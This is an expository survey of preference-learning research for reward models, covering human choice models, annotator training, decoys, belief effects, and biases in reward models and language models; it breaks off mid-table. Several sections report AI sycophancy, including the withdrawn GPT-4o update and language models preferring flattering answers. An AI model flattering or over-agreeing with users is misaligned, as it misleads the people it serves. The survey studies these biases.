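An experimenter can avoid relying on judges by teaching participants a reward function and asking them to apply it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) uses this method to study how people compare two short clips of behaviour.

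Most learners assume that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each clip by its regret, or shortfall from the best available behaviour. When every action has a certain outcome, this is

V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point. The Boltzmann formula then gives the clip with less regret the higher probability.

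Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move before the last and gains 50 points on arrival. It starts three moves from its destination, where V is 48. One clip shows two moves towards the destination and another shows two moves away from it, so the van loses 2 points in each. The first clip ends one move away, where V is 50, and has a regret of 48 − (−2 + 50) = 0. The second ends five moves away, where V is 46, and has a regret of 48 − (−2 + 46) = 4. With beta at 1, people who judge by regret choose the first clip 98% of the time, while people who add up rewards choose each clip half of the time. If a learner models the first group as adding up rewards, it has to infer that they like the streets in the first clip.

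Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited answers about every pair of clips are enough to identify the best policies. Clips without mistakes have zero regret and rank above all others, so the learner can identify the best actions in each situation from the top-ranked clips.

If people judge clips by summed reward, their choices may never reveal the best policy. For example, suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some points or losing 10, and a safe option is worth 0. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether a win is worth 11 points or 9. But the gamble is worth half a point on average if a win is worth 11, and minus half a point if it is worth 9. If people make Boltzmann errors, their error rates contain information about how much a win is worth, but it would be hard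 to extract. With beta at 1, people would prefer the safe clip to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9.

Errors don't help in tasks that can end early. If every move is worth 2 points more, the van gains 1 point per move instead of losing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so people make the same comparisons as before, but the best policy is to drive around forever instead of going to the destination. Clips that last only one step also can't be used to learn how much people discount later rewards. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use clips of this length.

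These proofs assume the learner knows which rule people follow, so they do not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. To find out which rule describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a van around a grid. The reward was $50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

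The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave a typical answer a probability of roughly 57%, and the summed-reward model gave it roughly 54%. The regret model describes people's answers better, but neither model predicts them closely. When the difference in summed reward was the same, answers still depended on how good the van's start and end positions were.

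With roughly 18 to 91 answers, the regret learner found a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward learner, while with about 180 or more, both always found one. But Knox and colleagues had collected extra comparisons to help the summed-reward learner, which did worse than moving at random without them.

The experiment could not test the prediction about gambles because the outcome of every move in the game was certain. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks the question.

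The sheep rule is justified only because the researchers assigned the rewards, so they could treat a preference for hitting sheep as a misunderstanding. A tester who wanted to learn participants' own values could not exclude people for having the wrong ones. Participants may also bring their own values into the game. For example, an animal lover might take a detour to avoid the risk of hitting a sheep even when the assigned rewards don't justify it, and the test would count this as an error.

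### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer so that they follow the assumed human model, rather than improving the model as designers usually do when people don't follow it.

In one experiment with the delivery game, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward and 43 others saw each clip's regret. Both groups followed the corresponding rule more closely than 42 people who saw only the clips (p < 0.01), although neither group was told to use the numbers. This works only as a demonstration, because a designer would already need to know the reward function to calculate the numbers.

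In a more practical experiment, researchers taught ten people to judge clips by summed reward and another ten to judge them by regret. Each person then compared 50 pairs of clips, answering a question worded to match their training. Again, both groups followed the rule they had learned more closely than an untrained group of ten did (p < 0.01). Changing only the question had a weaker effect, which was significant for some rules in some settings.

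The training did not always carry over to a new task. After training on the delivery game, people compared clips of a spaceship with different rewards. Those who had learned to add up rewards kept doing so, but those who had learned about regret followed that rule no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation tired them, and these participants did report more difficulty concentrating.

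Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. This is plausible in the delivery game, where everyone has learned the same dollar values. Someone who ignores where the van ends up is making a mistake by those values, so training that corrects it removes a real bias.

But a better fit did not always lead to better inferences. Regret training helped the learner find near-optimal policies more often. Summed-reward training made people's answers fit the summed-reward model better, but the learner did comparatively poorly with those answers. One possible reason is that answers that closely follow the summed-reward model can leave the best policy undetermined, a problem Knox and colleagues identified.

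When a learner is inferring people's own values, training could also hide a bias. Suppose a tester trains the doughnut buyer to compare two weekly meal plans by adding up how much they want each item. If the buyer answers while standing outside the shop, temptation raises the number they give doughnuts. Because they add the numbers correctly, their answers fit the model, and the learner infers that they prefer doughnuts. The training has removed mistakes in how the buyer combines their judgements, but not the bias in those judgements. It may also have removed irregularities that would have helped the tester notice the bias. A safer test would compare the trained answers with choices that the training could not have influenced, such as what the buyer orders on Monday for delivery on Friday.

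### Choices with a decoy

Decoys, like the stale doughnuts, can shift people's choices in ways that the Boltzmann formula rules out. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of trips to Paris and London that both include free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. If a travel agent adds a trip to London without coffee, the share choosing London with coffee might rise to 40%.

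In their explanation, people have only a rough sense of how much they would enjoy each trip, but can also compare the trips feature by feature. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good option. People combine this evidence with their rough estimates and choose the trip that seems best, so their values don't have to change to explain their choices. A learner that models this process can attribute the extra choices of London to uncertainty rather than a stronger preference for it.

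De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate this model because the exact calculations were too slow. They compared it with the Boltzmann formula and with an earlier model, the Linear Context Logit, in which each feature's importance depends on the other options available. They also combined the two newer approaches. The first four rows of the table give the total log loss on choices left out of the training data, so lower is better. The last row gives the agreement between each model's inferred values and a separate set of human rankings, so higher is better.

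| Data | Boltzmann | Linear Context Logit | Rough estimates and comparisons | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |
| Agreement with rankings of voting districts | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.622 | 0.525 |

The combined model predicted best, or tied for best, on three datasets, and the Linear Context Logit predicted best on the cars dataset. De Peuter and colleagues think the cars dataset had too few different options to train their networks well.

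Only the voting-district data include an independent check on the inferred values. Participants chose the more compact of two districts, and small groups also ranked six larger sets of districts. Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.162 means that the model and the people order about 58% of pairs the same way, and an agreement of 0.622 means that they do so for about 81%.

In the same comparison, the Linear Context Logit predicted people's choices between districts better than the model of rough estimates and comparisons did, but its inferred values agreed less than half as well with the rankings. A tester who looked only at predictions would therefore have picked the model that was worse at recovering values.

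The evidence for the improvement has several weaknesses. Participants chose between only two districts at a time, so there were no decoys and the result can't show that the model recovers values despite one. Participants were also judging how compact the districts' shapes were rather than expressing a preference. To obtain values consistent with the rankings, De Peuter and colleagues had to restrict the newer models' parameters, partly using prior knowledge of how people choose. They report p < 0.001, but a Wilcoxon test on six pairs of scores cannot give a p-value below about 0.016, so they presumably counted repeated runs of the same models as separate evidence.

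They also tested how quickly a learner could predict an individual's choices, using recorded answers from 75 people who had ranked sets of three rental properties by value for money. The learner selected up to 25 of each person's answers, choosing the most informative one each time. From the first answer onwards, both new models predicted the person's remaining choices better than the older models did (p < 0.01).

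### Beliefs about the system being trained

Random assignment lets a tester study the effect of beliefs without knowing anyone's reward function, because random groups should have roughly the same values on average.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, used this method to change what people believed about a simulated self-driving car. One group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

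The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed attention checks, and randomly removed a few more to make the groups equal, leaving 46 in each. They counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pairing of one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would lean more towards caution about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

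Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people judge a clip partly by what they expect the car to do next. Driving fast beside a cliff saves time if the driver is skilled, but a less skilled driver may go over the edge. A learner that ignores these beliefs would instead conclude that the groups value safety differently.

However, the crash video may also have made people care more about safety, at least for a few minutes. Participants commented on the car after watching, and GPT-4 rated the comments. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which supports the claim that beliefs changed but doesn't show that values stayed the same.

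Participants also knew that their answers were supposed to improve the car, so they may have been trying to teach it something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators sometimes went against their own judgements to teach certain norms to a system they thought they were training. For example, an annotator might pick a clip they like less because they think the car should learn to drive slowly first.

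Dandekar and colleagues also used simulations to study which evaluator beliefs are most useful for training. Their agents crossed a grid beside cliffs, with some moves replaced by random ones. Agents usually did better when the simulated evaluators had accurate beliefs. At a random-move rate of 50%, for example, agents averaged −7.4 points when evaluators knew the rate and −8.5 when they expected perfect control. One exception was at a rate of 10%, where agents averaged 1.5 points when evaluators knew the rate and 3.1 when they expected perfect control.

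### Quick and deliberate choices

People may choose differently when they have time to think. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) treats the more deliberate choice as closer to what a person wants, and tests whether algorithms that learn from rushed choices pick up more bias.

Participants chose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The strangers' names suggested different races and genders, and the researchers assigned the names at random so that differences between the films could not explain a preference for certain names. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

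The first experiment had 981 participants. When they had plenty of time, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own group (p < 0.10). When they were in a hurry, the effect was 3.1 points (p < 0.01). The 1.7-point difference between these effects is less certain than either p-value may suggest. If the two estimates were about equally precise, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 2 points.

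Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the deliberate ones, and had both rank films for the same new participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked recommendations from a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment with 753 white men also found a larger gap when the algorithm was trained on rushed choices (3.3 places against 1.9). But the choices themselves showed slightly less favouritism when people were rushed (0.5 points against 0.8), and neither figure was significant. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can reveal a small bias because it averages out other variation between choices. That might explain why both algorithms favoured the participant's own group, but not why the one trained on rushed choices did so more.

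They also examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which users scroll through quickly, while People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with.

The researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the Facebook feeds of 662 US users and asked the users how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person. News Feed ranked posts higher when they came from friends of the user's own race, even after controlling for these ratings. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know, and they found the same pattern in studies of Hindu and Muslim users in India.

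This fits the theory, but the two algorithms may differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also differed, because users said how familiar they were with each suggested friend rather than how much they wanted to add them.

Treating deliberate choices as the standard is easy to defend when the bias is racial and the person would disown it. It also suits some professional decisions. Kleinberg et al. give the example of an algorithm that predicts a radiologist's immediate diagnosis when its designers want the radiologist's considered judgement. The standard is harder to defend for films, because someone with 15 minutes to choose may pick a documentary they feel they ought to watch over a comedy they would enjoy more. Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain, and say they call deliberate decisions "preferences" for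 convenience.

### What each method assumes

None of these experiments identified people's values from behaviour alone. Each relied on a normative assumption about which evidence reveals what people want, and each assumption could be wrong about someone:

| What takes the place of the true reward | What the tester assumes | Whom the test could misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' judgements | Observers can tell what a person wants | Someone with an unusual taste that looks like weakness |
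| Assigned rewards | Only the assigned rewards matter to participants | The animal lover who takes a costly detour around a sheep |
| Separate rankings | Rankings reflect values better than individual choices do | Someone who ranks options by what sounds respectable |
| Random groups with different beliefs | The treatment changes beliefs but not values | Someone whom the crash video made more afraid of accidents |
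| Deliberate choices | People want what they choose after thinking | Someone who talks themselves out of a film they would enjoy |

These assumptions can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Observers may think the doughnut buyer is giving in to temptation, while the buyer still chooses doughnuts after 15 minutes of thought. Recruiting more participants would make each finding more precise, but the tester would still have to decide whether to trust the observers or the choice the buyer made after thinking.

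A tester can make a result more convincing by using two methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, observers could judge the buyer's preference from their walks past the shop, and the buyer could place an unhurried order for later in the week. If both methods suggest that the buyer prefers fruit, anyone who thinks the buyer really prefers doughnuts has to explain both why the observers misread the walks and why the buyer ordered something they didn't want.

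## Tests of reward models and language models

A reward model is easier to experiment on than a person. It can score thousands of answers quickly, and its scores don't depend on fatigue or on guesses about what the experimenter wants. A tester can write two answers that differ in only one feature, such as length, flattery or a confident tone, and measure how much that feature changes the score. In a matched-pair test, the tester compares this change with people's choices between the same two answers. If beta is 1 and adding a list raises an answer's score by 1 point, the model predicts that people will choose the version with the list 73% of the time.

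### Adding one feature to an answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view became the standard.

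The test covered four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons. They disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to pick the better answer. The language models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

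The reward models came closer to people's overall preferences on sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic answer about as often as people did. But they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, which is not much better than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

With lists, by contrast, the models mostly agreed with people. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, so the high rate does not by itself show a bias. The reward models disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of these pairs.

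To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used in training. People chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The jargon result corresponds to a score difference of only ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. But a reward model that added 0.18 points for jargon would score the jargon version higher in every matched pair, because nothing else differs. Counting how often one version scores higher can therefore make a weak preference look extreme.

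Across the five features, however, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models often got the direction wrong as well as the size. The direction also matters more once developers train a language model on the scores, because training rewards jargon wherever it adds any points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the five preferences. For each one, they took comparisons in which neither answer had the preferred feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the reward models on the new pairs, keeping the same winner. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases are small for tests on 100 pairs, but one would expect an increase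 if the training removed a preference that people share.

Nobody had judged the new training pairs. Their labels rest on the assumption that adding the feature never turns the worse answer into the better one. So the researchers had decided in advance that all five features were biases, and people's votes supported that decision much more strongly for vagueness than for lists.

### When a matched pair isolates the feature

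*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out the conditions under which comparisons reveal how a feature affects people's choices. It treats the prompt and the two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome.

*Unconfoundedness* is the assumption that what people are shown doesn't depend on anything about them that also affects their choices. Chatbot data often violates this assumption because users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and may well like them. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices could then rate answers with jargon higher for all readers.

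*Latent sufficiency* means that some list of features captures everything about the texts that affects people's judgements, so people should value two answers to the same prompt equally if they match on every feature in the list.

*Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. Complete answers are usually long, so a dataset may contain very few that are both complete and short. A learner then has little evidence about whether people want completeness or length.

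Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of such correlations using answers rated separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, and trained reward models on the resulting choices without revealing the ratings. When the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs of the same kind and 59.7% of pairs where the ratings tended to move in opposite directions. Training on uncorrelated ratings raised these figures to 69.3% and 64.5%.

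The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this situation is ordinary. An engineer who checked the reward model only on the usual held-out data would see little difference between the two training sets.

In another experiment, some annotators judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. Synthetic labels filled in judgements that the original data lacked. In the extreme case, the first group saw only requests for help and the second saw only prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. None of the three reward-model designs reached 55% accuracy when the groups swapped prompts. All three improved when the training data included more of the swapped cases.

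Matched pairs address much of this. Rewriting can produce the rare combinations, such as a short but complete answer, and assigning pairs to people at random prevents their interests from determining what they see. But the rewriting must change only the intended feature, which is hard with text. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Someone who prefers the long version may want the extra information or like the technical language, and may not care about length.

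The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. If half the test prompts asked for summaries and half for stories, the benefit of conciseness in one group could cancel the harm in the other, and the average would show no effect. So a tester should report results separately for different kinds of prompt.

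Even a perfect matched pair measures only how much a feature changes people's choices, not whether the change is a mistake or a taste.

### Flattery and formatting in public systems

Companies and leaderboard operators have had to make that judgement about systems in use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

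Before the release, a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, then reversed the decision after users complained.

A preference learner that saw only the ratings might have inferred that users wanted flattery, but the complaints alone would have led it to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI decided that the complaints were the better guide and that the liking for flattery should be corrected. This is plausible, since people may enjoy a compliment in one conversation and still not want an adviser who agrees with everything they say. But the people who complained were not necessarily the ones who gave the high ratings, so the episode doesn't show that users regretted their ratings.

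The Chatbot Arena leaderboard treats length and formatting in a similar way. Visitors see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the leaderboard converts the votes into a score for each chatbot with the two-option Boltzmann formula. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a version that adds a term for style, measured by length and by the use of headings, bold text and lists:

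log-odds of A over B = s(A) − s(B) + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Here s is a chatbot's adjusted score and γ is the effect of style, which the method estimates from all the votes. Suppose voters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time, so the log-odds are about 0.41. If A's answers are longer and the estimated effect of that extra length is also 0.41, the two chatbots have equal adjusted scores.

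The method can't separate padding from useful detail. If A's answers win because they explain more, the formula attributes the wins to length because it has no term for explanation, which is a failure of latent sufficiency. The matched pairs from 2025 suggest that list formatting itself influences votes, since people still prefer lists when the content is roughly the same. That preference could be a reasonable wish for readable answers or a tendency to mistake neatness for quality.

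The leaderboard's operators chose which features to adjust for. They published both the original and adjusted rankings, so readers who think formatting is part of a good answer could use the original.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, made the opposite choice and gave their reward models the length of the answer as an extra input, along with whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored below 0.74 without these four inputs and up to 0.84 with them. Their aim was to predict which answers people had chosen, and length may help with that even if it is a bias.

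### Lowering beta for suspect choices

Horter and colleagues propose using a language model to estimate how likely it is that a bias influenced each choice. The reward model then learns less from the choices that look biased. This remedy doesn't require a list of features.

They tested this on the set of 205 questions about eight biases and on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with the answer a biased person would give. They simulated all the annotators as people who usually succumb to the bias, labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the other one.

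The rule for setting beta is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where D is the judge's suspicion that the chosen answer reflects a bias, from 0 to 1. The threshold θ is the level of suspicion at which beta is one half, and k sets how sharply beta falls around it. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a suspicion of 0.9 gives a beta of 0.018, and a suspicion of 0.1 gives a beta of 0.98. Horter and colleagues used steeper settings. For CogBias, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a suspicion of 0.3 gave a beta of 0.95 and a suspicion of 0.5 gave a beta of 0.05.

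When two answers start with equal scores, each comparison pushes the scores apart with a force proportional to its beta. In the example with k at 10, three biased choices push with a combined force of 3 × 0.018 = 0.054, and one correct choice pushes the other way with a force of 0.98. The push toward the correct answer is about 18 times stronger, even though three of the four choices went against it.

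The researchers used the reward models to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, and then measured how often it answered new CogBias questions correctly. Without this training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with beta fixed at 1 | Correct answers with beta lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
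| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither other fixed values of beta nor random values did better than 1. On the smaller set, the method raised accuracy from about 10% to 49.2%, though the test contained only 21 questions.

The method depends on judging the chosen answer, as one control shows. When the researchers instead lowered beta according to how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy on the smaller set was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when beta depended only on the chosen answer. Lowering beta for a whole question weakens the correct choices as much as the biased ones, so the majority still determines the learned preference. Tuning one global beta fails to reverse a preference for the same reason.

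The method therefore depends on a judge that can already recognise the biased answer. For the 21 biases in CogBias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with the fixed-beta model. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share rose by at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify biases on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. The people who wrote the questions and answers decided what counted as a bias, and the judge's verdicts passed on that decision.

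### Why a lower beta is not a model of bias

The rule gives biased choices less weight, as if they were noise. It doesn't model how the bias affects choices, so it can't work out what the person would have chosen without it. Suppose the judge gives a suspicion of 0.9 whenever the doughnut buyer takes doughnuts and 0.1 whenever they take fruit. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, nine evenings of doughnuts together have a weight of 0.16, and the one evening of fruit has a weight of 0.98. The learner then places fruit about 2.4 points ahead, whereas a learner with beta fixed at 1 would place doughnuts 2.2 points ahead.

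The learner gets this order right only because the buyer chose fruit on one evening. If the buyer gave in to temptation every evening, every comparison would favour doughnuts, and a low beta would only slow the learner in reaching the wrong conclusion. A learner that models temptation could treat purchases at the shop as weak evidence of the buyer's tastes and predict that, on Monday, the buyer would order fruit for Friday.

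The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. Because beta depends on which answer the person chose, no one's choices could follow the rule. If doughnuts were 1 point ahead, the rule would give a 50% chance that the buyer chooses doughnuts and a 27% chance that they choose fruit, which don't add up to 100%. Beta is better understood here as a weight on the evidence than as a measure of how reliably someone chooses.

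Unlike tastes, the test questions also have correct answers, or at least answers their writers consider the least biased. Even if the buyer really prefers doughnuts and had fruit once for a change, the same ten evenings and suspicions would put fruit 2.4 points ahead. With no answer key, the judge's suspicions would reflect whatever it had learned about doughnuts and self-control in training.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the gambler's fallacy, which is a mistake about probabilities, but less well for the sunk cost fallacy, which their questions also cover. Someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket may be reasoning badly, or they may like to finish what they start.

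### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on people's comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some of the base model's values remain after this training.

One study tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of language models. The researchers had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of two groups of words that psychologists had already classified. Agency words concern individual achievement, like "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, like "love" and "friends".

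Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. On average, the ten answers that a Gemma-based model scored highest included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

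The developers of these reward models might have used different comparisons, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same 77,000 comparisons and the same settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. They found the same difference in the probabilities that the language models gave to these words before any training on comparisons.

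More data narrowed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. With a different collection of comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to close most of it. But the same amount didn't close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Another pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

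The base model can also cause failure, separately from the person and the human model. Both reward models learned from the same choices and used the same formula to convert scores into probabilities, yet their scores implied different human values. The comparisons contain little direct evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model determines the answer, much as a prior does for a Bayesian learner.

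A tester can check for values inherited from the base model by training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. Where their scores disagree, the comparisons alone can't have determined the scores. The check doesn't show which reward model is closer to people's preferences, and it would miss any value that all the base models share. Christian and colleagues call the inherited values biases because a reward model is supposed to represent the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. By that standard, a preference for love over freedom is a bias if it came from the base model, even if most people would agree with it.

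The finding also makes matched-pair results harder to interpret. The main results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* average over four reward models, including both Llama-based and Gemma-based ones. Part of the models' preference for jargon could have come from the base models, since people favoured jargon only slightly in the training comparisons.

### What language models assume about people

A language model can also learn preferences without a separate reward model, for example when a chatbot infers what its user wants from what the user has done. Its human model is then implicit, so a tester has to infer it from the language model's predictions.

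Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five models from the first half of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, with records of how often people had picked each option. In one task, the models predicted, either immediately or after reasoning step by step, what a person would choose.

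When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices between gambles had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the highest average payout. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule. The correlation was lower for predictions from less capable models, at 0.57 for the smallest Llama model and 0.80 for a larger one. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were closer to what people had done.

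Assuming that people always maximise their average payout could mislead a preference learner. Suppose someone takes $5 for certain over a 60% chance of $10, which is worth $6 on average. This choice contradicts the assumption, so the learner may infer another motive, such as a dislike of gambling as a pastime. But the person may have been nervous about ending up with nothing.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 47 choices from which Jern and colleagues' participants had inferred what the chooser liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with the participants' at 0.97. To reconcile this with the first result, Liu and colleagues argue that people also expect others to be more rational than they really are. If so, GPT-4o agrees with human observers partly because it makes the same mistake. A tester who used observers' judgements as the standard would have given GPT-4o an excellent score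 and missed the error that the gambles exposed.

Several 2026 studies include newer models, but they examine how the models themselves choose, not how they predict people will choose. The two may be related, since Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked the models to make the choices themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, maximise expected gains by default. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that a simple four-parameter formula predicts reasoning models' choices between gambles almost perfectly, but leading conversational models' choices less well. Both results fit the idea that reasoning makes a model's choices more regular, and the first suggests that it also makes them more rational.

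Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The prompt described either a pleasurable context, such as buying a treat, or a practical one, such as a routine purchase.

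Every model chose the premium product more often in the pleasurable contexts, on average more than twice as often. People's choices shift in the same direction. According to the psychological theory that Sun and colleagues tested, this happens because a pleasurable context makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of context.

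A model can reproduce a human bias in its choices without reproducing the process behind it. If a language model predicted its users' choices from its own, it might correctly predict that they would buy expensive jam as a treat but be wrong about how they would respond to a higher price.

None of these 2026 studies repeats the test by Liu and colleagues. The trend among the 2024 models and the behaviour of newer reasoning models suggest that current models may still overestimate how rational people are, at least about gambles. To find out, a tester would have to ask current models to predict the same recorded choices, preferably along with new ones that could not be in their training data.

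## Deciding whether values, beliefs or the human model caused a failure

An employee's retirement plan offers two funds that hold the same shares. The fund with the famous name charges 1% a year and the other charges 0.1%. The employee has chosen the famous fund at nine of the last ten yearly reviews. A preference learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers a strong preference for it and starts recommending high-fee funds for the employee's other savings. If the shares grow by 6% a year before fees, $10,000 becomes about $43,200 after 30 years in the high-fee fund and about $55,800 in the low-fee one, so following this advice seems to cost the employee about $12,600.

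The employee may value the brand, perhaps because they worry less when a company they know holds their money. If so, the learner inferred their values correctly, and the tester was wrong to measure the failure in dollars. Or the employee may falsely believe that higher fees bring higher returns, in which case the learner mistook that belief for a preference. Or the high-fee fund may be the plan's default, and the employee rarely looks at the alternative. The fault then lies in the human model, which treats doing nothing as a deliberate choice.

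A learner that assumes people's beliefs are accurate also has a wrong human model, so the last two explanations overlap. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. An employee with a false belief needs to know what the fees pay for. If the employee is following the default, the developer has to change how the learner interprets the yearly reviews. Neither remedy is needed if the employee values the brand.

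### Five tests

The table gives what each explanation predicts in five tests, and what the tester has to assume to interpret the result.

| Test | Values the brand | Believes that fees buy returns | Follows the default | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
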